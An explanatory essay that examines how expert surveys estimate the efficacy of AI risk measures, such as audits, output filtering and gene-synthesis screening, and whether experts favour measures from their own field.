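# Expert judgements of how well AI risk measures work, and experts' bias towards their own field

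## What experts are asked, and why their field matters

Governments, research funders and AI companies have to choose among many proposals for lowering the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, such as an epidemic that someone starts with an AI model's help. Some proposals change the AI system itself. For example, developers can filter what goes into a model and what comes out, or try to remove its knowledge of how to design a pathogen. Others change the rules and institutions around the system, for example by introducing outside audits before release or legal protection for whistleblowers. A ministry that can pay for only one of these would want the one that reduces risk the most, but it has no record to consult because the catastrophes in question have not happened, with or without the safeguards.

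The law firm Wiggin, summarising the International AI Safety Report (a review of the science by independent experts), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers can act quickly on limited evidence and perhaps hold back innovation, or wait for enough evidence and step in too late. For rare disasters, useful amounts of evidence may never arrive. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that wants to know how likely its new security system is to fail. The company has no data on failures, because it would have such data only if intruders had already got in. If an intruder does get in, the company gains a single observation and will then probably change the system, so the observation describes a system no longer in use. Decisions in cases like this depend mainly on the probabilities that experts supplied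 at the start. Decisions about AI safeguards against catastrophe seem similar.

### Asking experts

*Expert elicitation* means collecting experts' judgements, often as probabilities, on a question that data cannot yet settle. Morgan's definition in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* requires that the judgements be carefully reasoned and that the question lie in the expert's own domain. The domain requirement causes much of the difficulty in this subject, because anyone who compares technical with governance measures has to judge one of the two from outside their own field.

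The probabilities are degrees of belief. An expert who gives a 2% chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is reporting her own reading of the evidence, since she has no long run of similar years in which to count epidemics. Practitioners are therefore cautious about using such numbers. Morgan warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, describe the result as a temporary summary of limited knowledge that policy can rely on until someone does the research.

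*Structured expert judgement* is expert elicitation that follows a fixed, documented procedure for asking questions and for revising and combining the answers. According to Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, the field has no definition that everyone accepts. In their own definition, the organisers consult more than one expert, avoid unstructured round-table talk, and ask questions whose answers somebody could in principle check. They dismiss informal methods as "simply unscientific". *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* applies a structured procedure to a policy question. The experts first clarified and revised the questions. Each then gave a facilitator, in confidence, a lowest plausible, a highest plausible and a best estimate of the price change. The analysts gave most weight to the experts who had been most accurate and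 informative on questions about past prices, to which only the analysts had the answers.

Food prices are published every month, so forecasts of them can be checked. The demand for checkable answers is much harder to meet with questions about AI safeguards. Nobody can observe the world both with and without a given safeguard, and five years without an incident are compatible with a risk of 1% or 20%. Morgan also doubts whether the right expertise exists at all, because the more an outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave, the more one should ask whether anybody can predict it. This doubt applies to estimates for governance measures, which work through companies and regulators, and also to estimates for a filter on a model's outputs. The filter has to hold against people who are trying to get round it, so its value depends on how many of them there are and how hard they try.

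### Baseline risk and efficacy

A *measure*, in what follows, is any safeguard, practice or policy meant to lower a risk from AI. The *baseline risk* is the probability of the harm if nobody adopts the measure. *Efficacy* is the share of the baseline risk that the measure removes, also called relative risk reduction:

efficacy = (baseline risk − risk with the measure) / baseline risk

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in a scenario where AI enables half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against jailbreaking (tricking a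 model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law required companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together have an efficacy of (1.25 − 0.4) / 1.25, or 68%.

The 68% is a ratio of two medians, so the median of the experts' individual efficacies could be different. It describes a package that combines a technical safeguard with a legal duty, so it can't be credited to either field alone. It is also a share of the total risk, including what the institute calls the "baseline", the 0.3% annual risk that the median expert gave before assuming any new AI capability. AI adds 0.95 percentage points to that baseline and the package removes 0.85 of them, or 89% of the *added* risk. Two respondents who agreed about every probability could still answer 68% and 89% if one considered the total risk and the other only the part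 that AI adds.

One could instead ask how many percentage points a measure takes off the risk, which can give a different ranking from asking what share of the risk it removes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked AI experts to estimate the probability of catastrophic harm over five years, under business as usual and under "pragmatic mitigations". The average answer fell from 21.5% to 12% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive races between developers. Both drops are about ten points, but the mitigations would remove about 44% of the risk from dangerous capabilities and 58% of the risk from racing. Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk that starts higher has more room to fall.

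Efficacy makes it easier to compare fields, because experts can agree on how well a measure works while disagreeing about the size of the risk. An expert who puts the baseline risk at 1% and one who puts it at 20% can both say that audits remove 30% of it. The ministry still has to multiply efficacy by the baseline risk before it spends anything, because a 30% reduction is 0.3 percentage points for the smaller risk and 6 for the larger.

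### What efficacy leaves out

A measure can be highly effective but impossible to carry out, or easy and popular but nearly useless. For example, an expert might think that a worldwide halt to training the largest models would remove most of the risk if states adopted it (efficacy), that states could not enforce it (feasibility), and that they should not try because too much medical and scientific progress would be lost (support for adoption). She might still rate the subject as one of the most important on the list. If a survey only asks "how good is this measure?", her answer will mix these four judgements in unknown proportions.

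Surveys of AI measures differ in what they ask experts to judge. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked experts how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce a given risk. Answers ran from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree", and the same list included "I don't know" and "Not feasible". A respondent who chose "Not feasible" therefore gave no judgement of how well the measure would work if somebody built it. The answers also don't show how large a reduction each expert expected. Someone who is certain that audits reduce the risk by 2% can agree as strongly as someone who thinks they halve it.

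To keep doubts about enforcement out of the ratings, Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw them. The ratings therefore describe each measure at its best, which probably overstates how well the measures that depend most on a good regulator would work in practice.

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts' concern about a risk did not always match the harm they expected from it. (A Delphi study collects anonymous judgements over several rounds and shows respondents the group's answers between rounds.) Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 when experts named the risks that most concerned them, but twentieth by expected severity. Part of the difference may be due to who answered, since every expert could name top concerns but rated severity only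 for risks within their expertise. Even so, a ranking of concerns would have been a poor substitute for a ranking of harms.

Support for adoption, unlike efficacy, depends on what a person values. Hanea and colleagues want analysts to separate facts from values as far as possible, though they grant that the two often become entangled. Knol and colleagues warn that where experts' values differ widely, some may adjust their answers to influence the outcome of the exercise, which they call motivational bias. Respondents have an obvious motive to do this when a survey's results may direct money and law towards some fields and away from others.

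### The own-field gap

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records the participants' view that experts are scarce and that expertise spanning both AI development and the domains where harm would occur is lacking. Organisers therefore cannot rely only on experts who know both, and most respondents will judge some measures within their own field and some outside it.

The *own-field gap* is how much higher experts rate measures from their own field than other experts do, after adjusting for rater generosity and for the fact that some measures appeal to everybody. *Rater generosity* is a respondent's tendency to give every measure a high rating. The figures in this table are invented to show how the adjustment works.

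| Mean rated efficacy (invented figures) | Technical measures | Governance measures | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical experts | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Governance experts | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Average, fields counted equally | 27.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

Technical and governance experts favour their own fields equally after adjusting for governance experts' higher ratings overall (30% against 25%). Technical experts rate technical measures 5 points higher than governance experts do, while governance experts rate governance measures 15 points higher than technical experts do. Without the adjustment, governance experts therefore appear to favour their own field three times as much. Adding the 5-point overall difference to the technical experts' 5 points and subtracting it from the governance experts' 15 makes both differences 10 points.

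The general calculation adds the two ratings that experts gave to their own field, subtracts the two that they gave to the other field, and halves the result:

own-field gap = (30 + 35 − 20 − 25) / 2 = 10 points

This works because each average can be treated as a sum of the rating group's general generosity, the general appeal of the measures, and, where experts rate their own field, an extra amount *g*. The sum 30 + 35 includes each group's generosity once, the appeal of each kind of measure once, and *g* twice. The sum 20 + 25 includes the same generosity and appeal but no *g*. Subtracting the second sum from the first cancels generosity and appeal, whatever their size, and leaves 2*g* = 20.

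Technical and governance measures tie at 27.5% when the two fields count equally. But a survey that averages all its respondents counts the fields equally only if it recruits equal numbers from each. With eight technical experts for every two governance experts, technical measures average 29% and governance measures 23%. With that ratio reversed, technical measures average 26% and governance measures 32%. The ministry would then fund a different kind of measure because of who was recruited, even though no expert's judgement had changed.

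The tie depends on assuming that both fields favour their own measures equally, which the four averages do not show. If technical experts add nothing for their own field, then technical measures have 10 points more general appeal than governance measures, and governance experts add 20 points to theirs. If technical experts add all 20 points instead, governance measures have 10 points more general appeal. Both explanations fit the table exactly, as does an even split.

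An own-field gap does not prove that anyone is partial, however it is distributed across fields. *Disciplinary favouritism* is the part of the gap that comes from partiality and not from better knowledge, and it could be all of the gap or none of it. Research on peer review has met the same difficulty. Reviewers may favour people close to them out of nepotism, as *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) notes, or because they share a school of thought, and some reviewers have private information that others lack. The gap could also be negative. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) cites studies in which reviewers were stricter on topics closer to their own area.

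The 35% in the table could therefore reflect governance experts' loyalty to their field, or it could be the best-informed estimate there. If they rate incident reporting highly because they have seen it work in aviation, then the outsiders' 20% is the less reliable figure, and a ministry that lowers the insiders' estimate to correct for bias loses the knowledge it consulted them for.

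## What surveys of AI risk measures have asked and found

Researchers have asked AI experts which practices companies should adopt, which measures or lines of research would reduce risk, and how probable a disaster is with and without safeguards. Outside audits and risk assessments before release did well in both of the surveys that listed them, which is partly why the results are easy to confuse. If 80% of experts agree that companies should commission audits, or that audits would reduce a risk, their agreement doesn't show how large a reduction they expect, whereas an estimate that audits would reduce the risk by 80% does.

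### Which practices experts support

*New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported the views of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, out of 92 invited. The experts read 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. "AGI labs" meant mainly companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from "Strongly disagree" (scored −2) to "Strongly agree" (scored 2), or chose "I don't know".

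A majority of the experts agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. On average, 85.2% agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, test models for dangerous capabilities, commission third-party audits, restrict how people use powerful models, and hire external red teams (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). Disagreement was highest, at 16.2%, for the statement that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any existing one. The statement with the lowest average score, that companies should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model, still scored above zero.

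Respondents agreed with most statements so strongly that the results do little to rank them. The average statement scored 1.39 out of a possible 2, and the top five scored between 1.76 and about 1.9. Nearly every respondent wanted both audits and red teams, so the results don't help a funder choose between them.

The wording of the statements probably contributed to this. One calls for "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models and another for "adequate measures" against espionage. It is hard to disagree that restrictions should be appropriate, and people who agree may have very different restrictions in mind. Several statements near the bottom of the list commit a company to something more definite, such as registering large training runs with a state.

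The word "should" also means these answers show whether experts support adopting a measure, not how well they think it works. An expert might want companies to pay outsiders for reporting flaws because such schemes are cheap, even if she expects them to achieve little.

The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research papers, organised two evaluations of the survey. Both evaluators rated the paper highly, though the second had a minor conflict of interest (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (The Unjournal, 2025) objects that the sample may over-represent people already concerned about safety, and that abstract agreement is a poor guide to what would happen in practice. Schuett and colleagues call the sample purposive, meaning that they chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety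 and governance, but also for their availability and willingness to take part. The 98% figure therefore describes a group that the researchers picked, and an equally qualified group of sceptics might have answered differently.

*Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"* also criticises the paper's conclusion that AGI labs need to improve their risk management. The conclusion may be true, but it does not follow from the answers, because experts who agree that companies should have a chief risk officer have not reported whether companies already have one. The survey does support a more limited claim, that in 2023 a well-informed and probably safety-minded group would have welcomed nearly all of these practices.

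### Which measures experts expect to work

Uuk and colleagues asked a question closer to efficacy: whether each measure would effectively reduce a given risk. They invited 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Seventy-six completed the survey. Another 29 started but did not finish, and the analysts excluded their partial answers. Some may have stopped because of the survey's length, since it asked each respondent to rate 27 measures against four risks, a total of 108 ratings, not counting written explanations.

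The four risks were disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious threats to public health and safety, and harmful bias. The organisers defined risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. An expert could therefore agree that incident reports reduce the risk of cyberattacks because they make attacks rarer, or because they help others limit the damage. If efficacy is defined as the share of the probability of harm that a measure removes, it includes only the first effect.

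The eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities drew the following levels of agreement.

| Measure | Lowest agreement for any of the four risks | Highest agreement for any of the four risks |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70% | 86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| External assessment of how companies test their models | 63% | 83% |
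| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as board risk committees | 59% | 79% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |
| Risk thresholds that halt development or deployment | 51% | 78% |

These ranges show how agreement varied from one risk to another, not margins of error. In a random sample of 76 respondents, a figure of 75% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and this understates the uncertainty here because the organisers selected whom to invite. The gap between audits and external assessment of testing is therefore too small to matter. The variation across risks is more informative. Agreement that filtering works differs by 33 points between risks, so a single average would not show where experts expect it to help.

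About 120 pages of written comments explain some of this variation. Several respondents thought assessments before deployment suit concrete risks, such as CBRN weapons, better than diffuse ones, such as effects on democracy, because companies can test for concrete risks more easily. Supporters of incident reporting pointed to its success in aviation, though one expert feared that the reports would overwhelm whoever received them. Many experts liked audits for their independence, but some noted that auditors lack standard methods for evaluating models. Several respondents said their ratings depended heavily on the survey's assumption of good execution and competent oversight.

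Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert to choose the ten measures that would work best together. Almost two-thirds included third-party audits. Limiting the number of choices shows which measures experts prefer more clearly than an agreement scale does, because an expert can agree with all 27 measures but can choose only ten. To count as a priority, a measure had to be on 40% of the lists and have majority agreement for each risk. The 40% threshold is only slightly higher than the 37% or so (10/27) that would be expected if experts had chosen at random.

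A measure can also be left out of the ten because it duplicates another. Giving vetted researchers access to models ranked higher on its own than in combinations, perhaps because experts who had already chosen audits thought further outside scrutiny would add little. Uuk and colleagues caution that such shifts may just reflect inconsistent answers to a complicated survey.

For each measure in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, at most 9% of experts chose "Not feasible". The highest shares were for identity checks on customers (9%), for unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a trained model (8%), and for safety cases, in which a developer argues to a regulator that its system is safe (7%). Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of experts considered each measure feasible. But that figure seems to count everyone who did not choose "Not feasible", perhaps including those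 who answered "I don't know". "Not feasible" also covered only immature science or technology, so experts had no reason to choose it for a measure they thought no legislature would ever pass.

The published list of measures uses identical words to describe "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures", defining both as telling a regulator how a company makes high-stakes decisions. If respondents saw those descriptions, some may have rated the same idea twice.

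A ministry could reasonably use these answers to shortlist audits, incident reports and risk assessments, but they don't include a percentage it could multiply by a baseline risk. Uuk and colleagues also warn against treating agreement as an endorsement, because the survey did not fully consider what the measures would cost.

### Which research experts would fund

Both of these surveys covered technical and governance measures. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) left governance out of *Expert Survey* because they wanted to show funders which technical research would reduce risk the most for the money. They divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they had expertise in. Fifty-three did so, giving 546 assessments, or about five per area.

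For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. The first, on *importance*, was that solving the area's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The second, on *tractability*, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

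Research on predicting which abilities emerge as models grow had the highest promise score (21.25), with an importance of 5.00 and a tractability of 4.25. Tests of whether a model can help with CBRN weapons came second (20.22), tests for deception and related behaviour third (20.19), and tools for monitoring AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, fourth (19.70).

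This ranking depends on very few people. Only three respondents rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its promise score would have fallen to 19.8 and the area would have come third. If two had, it would have come sixth. Sixteen people rated research on detecting hidden capabilities, which scored 18.59, so no single respondent could have moved that score far. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings and advise readers to treat the results as directional.

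Multiplying agreement scores is also a problem because it treats "Agree" (4) as worth twice as much as "Disagree" (2), a ratio that nothing in the respondents' answers supports. The ranking also depends on the budget in the tractability question, which was $10 million over two years. Controlling who can reach a model and its interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and several other areas of security showed a similar gap. The ranking is therefore a poor guide for a funder with $100 million and ten years.

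The importance statement assumes that the research succeeds and that somebody applies it. This assumption matters most for the highest-ranked areas, since six of the top ten concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A test showing that a model can help design a pathogen lowers the risk only if somebody then restricts the model or delays its release. Respondents may have credited the test with the effect of the restriction or delay.

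Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a strong signal for funders, but it is weaker than it sounds, since respondents rated areas they knew, often because they worked in them, and no outsiders checked their optimism. The ratings are most useful for finding candidate areas within technical research, especially among those that ten or more people rated, but they cannot help anyone choose between technical research and a new law.

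### Risk with and without mitigations

Saeri and colleagues asked experts for probabilities instead of agreement. Their three-round Delphi study ran between September and November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. Experts rated severity only within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. The experts then did the same for a scenario in which "organizations & governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

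Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 remained above 5% and five stayed above 10%. Of those five, three were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (the centralisation of power, and inequality and unemployment).

The 10% line is only a convenient reference point. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the definitions of harm could move a risk across it. The averages are also imprecise. For weapons and cyberattacks under business as usual, the average was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%.

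Adding the 24 probabilities together also doesn't give the overall chance of a catastrophe, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Even where categories are distinct, one catastrophe may make another more likely. The label "catastrophic" can also cover very different events, so one expert may have imagined a million deaths and another $100 billion in losses.

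The study's main limitation for anyone interested in measures is that it named none. Saeri and colleagues kept the mitigation scenario brief because they feared that details such as a share of GDP would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different packages of policies. For example, one might have pictured compulsory audits, and another voluntary standards and a larger budget for safety research. The fall from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks therefore cannot be credited to any particular measure.

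The reductions were also very similar across risks. Average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk, even though the risks were as different as loss of privacy, environmental damage and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Moderate effort might help about equally with all of them, or respondents may have made a general allowance for "some effort" without working out what anyone could do about each risk. The study is better evidence of which risks worry experts even after some mitigation than of what would reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study of individual mitigations.

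The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closer to an estimate for identifiable measures. It summarises the epidemic risk study that provided the earlier example of efficacy. The organisers described thirteen things that large language models (LLMs) might become able to do, and asked how each would change the risk. If AI matched the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median expert forecast a risk of 1.5%, five times the 0.3% baseline.

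The organisers asked respondents to suppose that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. They then asked them to estimate the risk with two sets of rules in place. The first set required developers to keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that outsiders could not download them, and to protect them against jailbreaking. The second required sellers of synthetic genetic material in major economies to screen customers and orders. With all these rules in force, the experts' forecasts returned almost to the baseline in both scenarios.

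The package that cut the median forecast from 1.25% to 0.4% included a ban on releasing the most advanced models openly, as well as jailbreaking protection and screening of orders for genetic material. A government that adopted only the last two could not assume the same reduction. The estimate also applies to a scenario in which half of all non-experts can make influenza virus, and the same rules might remove a different share of the risk if few could. The organisers recruited specialists in biology and biosecurity, whose knowledge bears more directly on screening than on whether a developer can stop jailbreaking.

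Respondents' other forecasts can be compared with what happened. Most of them underestimated AI's progress, expecting it to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Later, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology and 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) to predict the results of a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work. The median forecast was that 12% of those with internet access but no LLM would succeed at three core tasks, but only 7% did. Most respondents also overestimated how much LLMs would help the novices.

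Respondents in these two exercises underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. Both errors concern abilities that affect the risk safeguards are supposed to reduce, so they are a reason to treat the 1.25% and the 0.4% as rough figures, although neither result tests a forecast about the safeguards themselves.

### Overlap between the surveys

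Third-party audits did well in 2023 and again in 2024, but the two results are not fully independent. Uuk and colleagues cite the work of Schuett and colleagues as a source for 15 of their 27 measures, and Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both surveys. Three people appear on both published lists of respondents, which name 33 of the 51 experts in the earlier survey and 57 of the 76 in the later one. Joe O'Brien, who led the survey of research priorities, also answered the one by Uuk and colleagues. Eight of the 57 co-wrote the Delphi study, many of whose co-authors served on its panel. Some respondents to each survey remained anonymous, so the overlap may be greater.

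Some of this overlap is unavoidable in a small field. But people who have helped to write, rate or recommend one list of measures are unlikely to be surprised by the next one. A measure that nobody thought to include in 2023 was also less likely to be considered later.

The surveys also differ in the harm they asked about, from an unspecified risk to an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The table lists these differences.

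| Survey | Who answered | Were measures named? | Form of the answer | Harm in question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society | Yes, 50 practices | Agreement that companies should adopt the practice | Not specified |
| Uuk and colleagues | 76 experts in AI safety and four areas of risk | Yes, 27 measures | Agreement that the measure would reduce the risk, and a choice of ten | Four kinds of risk, with no minimum size |
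| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 experts, mostly technical researchers | Research areas only, 105 of them | Agreement on importance and on tractability | More than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | No, only "pragmatic mitigations" | Probability with and without mitigations | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm |
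| Forecasting Research Institute | 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 22 generalist forecasters | Yes, rules for AI models and for sellers of genetic material | Probability with and without the measures | A human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths |

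## Whether AI specialists favour measures from their own field

A brief search found no study that estimates the own-field gap for AI measures, though one may exist. At least some people in the field suspect a gap. One commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that it over-represented technical researchers. The commenter's impression, which may be right, was that these researchers tend to believe in technical approaches more than in "socio-technical" ones.

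To estimate favouritism directly, survey organisers would have to record each respondent's discipline and have people from each discipline rate measures from all of them. Surveys so far have mostly grouped respondents by sector or by the risk they study, and several included no question about how well measures work. They still provide some evidence, part of it consistent with favouritism and part of it against.

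### Different groups rating the same measures

The survey by Uuk and colleagues comes closest to what is needed because it asked every respondent about all 27 measures. Its chart of experts' ten choices divides each measure's bar into coloured segments, one for each group of experts. The groups differ in size. The published percentages imply 29 experts in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in CBRN risks and 8 in critical infrastructure. If 65% of every group had chosen third-party audits, the AI safety segment of that bar would represent 19 people and the infrastructure segment 5. A long segment therefore doesn't show that a group especially favours a measure, as Uuk and colleagues warn.

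They also write that audits, incident reports and risk assessments drew "particularly strong consensus across different expert groups", but they give no percentages by group and no statistical test. In the appendices, they summarise the written comments by measure, not by group.

Percentages by group would be of limited use because the groups are small. If about half of all respondents chose a measure, a comparison of the 29 AI safety experts with the other 47 would have a margin of error of roughly 23 percentage points, so only a very large difference would stand out. Someone who compared the groups on all 27 measures should also expect one or two "significant" differences by chance.

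The expert groups also don't suit this question, because they don't match the fields that the measures come from. A virologist and a lawyer who works on weapons treaties could both count as CBRN experts, and an AI safety expert might train models to refuse dangerous requests or draft rules for auditors. Input filtering, for example, doesn't come from the field of democratic processes or critical infrastructure.

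The individual answers could, however, reveal a related bias, in which experts are unusually optimistic or pessimistic about protection against the risk they study. An analyst could compare how much CBRN experts and other experts think filtering reduces CBRN risks, then do the same for the other three risks.

In written comments, several experts warned against relying too much on specific technical interventions and wanted a broader mix that included governance and transparency. The published summary doesn't identify these experts' fields, so it is unclear whether the comments show favouritism. They might reflect loyalty to a field if governance specialists wrote them, but they would be rather good evidence against favouritism if they came from technical researchers, who know the weaknesses of technical safeguards best.

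### A hint from a preliminary survey

Before the main survey, Uuk and colleagues asked 15 attendees of a conference at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research centre, to rate the effectiveness of 37 measures. The attendees gave their second-highest rating to a proposal that a significant fraction of a company's employees should work on safety rather than on making models more capable. This would create jobs in AI safety, the field in which many people at the conference presumably worked.

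In the main survey, where more than 60% of respondents specialised in something other than AI safety, a very similar measure was not among the eight priorities. Uuk and colleagues list it among the measures that experts considered less effective because those measures depend on a company's internal processes. Experts' favouritism towards their own field would produce this pattern.

This evidence is weak, though, because the sample was only fifteen people and the two surveys used different questions. Respondents to the first rated how effective each measure was likely to be over the next five years, while those in the main survey used an agreement scale and assumed a competent regulator. A measure that companies would carry out themselves may look less impressive next to audits when respondents assume that the auditors are competent.

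The attendees' other ratings also fit poorly with a preference for technical measures. Their top choice was a set of risk thresholds that would halt development. Risk assessments, third-party audits and whistleblower protections came third, fourth and fifth. Most of these arguably belong to the field of governance. Methods for identifying AI-generated content, a technical measure, were among the five lowest-rated. The attendees came from organisations such as MIT, Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, but these affiliations don't show how many of them did technical work.

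### Differences between sectors

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), the full paper on the survey by Schuett and colleagues, breaks the answers down by sector. It compares 25 respondents from AGI labs with 11 from academia and 11 from civil society. The table shows average support for five governance practices on the scale from −2 to 2, with standard errors in brackets. (A standard error is the typical amount by which an average would vary from one random sample to another.)

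| Practice | AGI labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | 1.61 (0.12) | 1.00 (0.68) | 1.17 (0.65) |
| Chief risk officer | 1.53 (0.16) | 0.83 (0.60) | 1.67 (0.21) |
| Public statement about governance structure | 1.57 (0.13) | 1.43 (0.30) | 1.17 (0.48) |
| Third-party audits of governance | 1.30 (0.22) | 1.57 (0.20) | 1.20 (0.37) |
| Company-wide framework for managing risk | 0.71 (0.33) | 1.38 (0.26) | 1.11 (0.20) |

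People at AI companies, who might be expected to be the least enthusiastic about governance, gave board risk committees the highest average rating of the three groups and a company-wide risk framework the lowest. Neither difference means much, because analysts usually look for a difference of about twice its standard error. The AI company average was 0.61 points above academia's for board committees (standard error about 0.69) and 0.67 points below it for the risk framework (standard error about 0.42).

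The number of people who scored a measure can be even smaller than the group size. Academics gave chief risk officers an average score of 0.83. Scores were whole numbers, and six is the only number of raters up to 11 that can produce this average, so the other five academics presumably chose "I don't know" or skipped the statement. With only six raters, one strongly opposed academic could have changed the average a lot.

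Sector is also a poor proxy for discipline, because AI companies employ policy staff as well as engineers, and universities employ lawyers as well as computer scientists. Ratings could also differ between sectors because company employees would have to follow the rules they are rating. An engineer who opposes outside audits may be protecting her employer's interests rather than favouring technical work over governance.

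Response rates can also differ between groups. Uuk and colleagues report that 12% of the 52 industry experts they approached (about 6 people) completed the survey, compared with 27% of 114 academics and 29% of 103 people at non-profits. They tentatively suggest that the survey may have appealed more to people who focus on technical measures, because such measures made up a large part of it. If so, any favouritism among technical specialists would have extra weight in the overall results.

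### What leaders in AI safety would prioritise

One survey did separate governance specialists from technical ones. Justen, Base and Li ran it for the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for organisers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. They sent it to 54 AI safety experts, and 19 replied. Eleven worked on governance and 11 on technical problems. Three of them did both, so only eight people in each group worked in that field alone.

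The survey included a question on which kinds of people the field should try harder to recruit. Technical respondents put promising machine learning PhD students and information security experts joint first, and current policymakers and academics in machine learning or computer science joint third. Governance respondents put information security experts first, policymakers second, and graduate policy students and machine learning PhD students joint third.

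Each group therefore leaned slightly towards people like its own members. Only governance respondents put policy students in their top three, and only technical respondents put machine learning academics in theirs. The agreement is more striking, since both groups wanted security experts most and also wanted policymakers and machine learning students.

Justen and colleagues think there is a reasonable chance that the differences mean little, and a rough calculation supports their caution. If individual answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, two groups of eight must differ by about a whole point before chance is an unlikely explanation. Respondents also filled in the survey quickly, and Justen and colleagues recommend reading the results as the views of experts whom experienced staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism know well.

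Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. A governance researcher who wants more policy students may have spent months trying to fill a vacancy. Her answer would then reflect a shortage that technical researchers haven't noticed, and it wouldn't be evidence of how far a governance measure reduces risk.

A survey of people invited to a 2026 summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future) suggests the opposite. The organisers asked them to choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% of the 58 who answered chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

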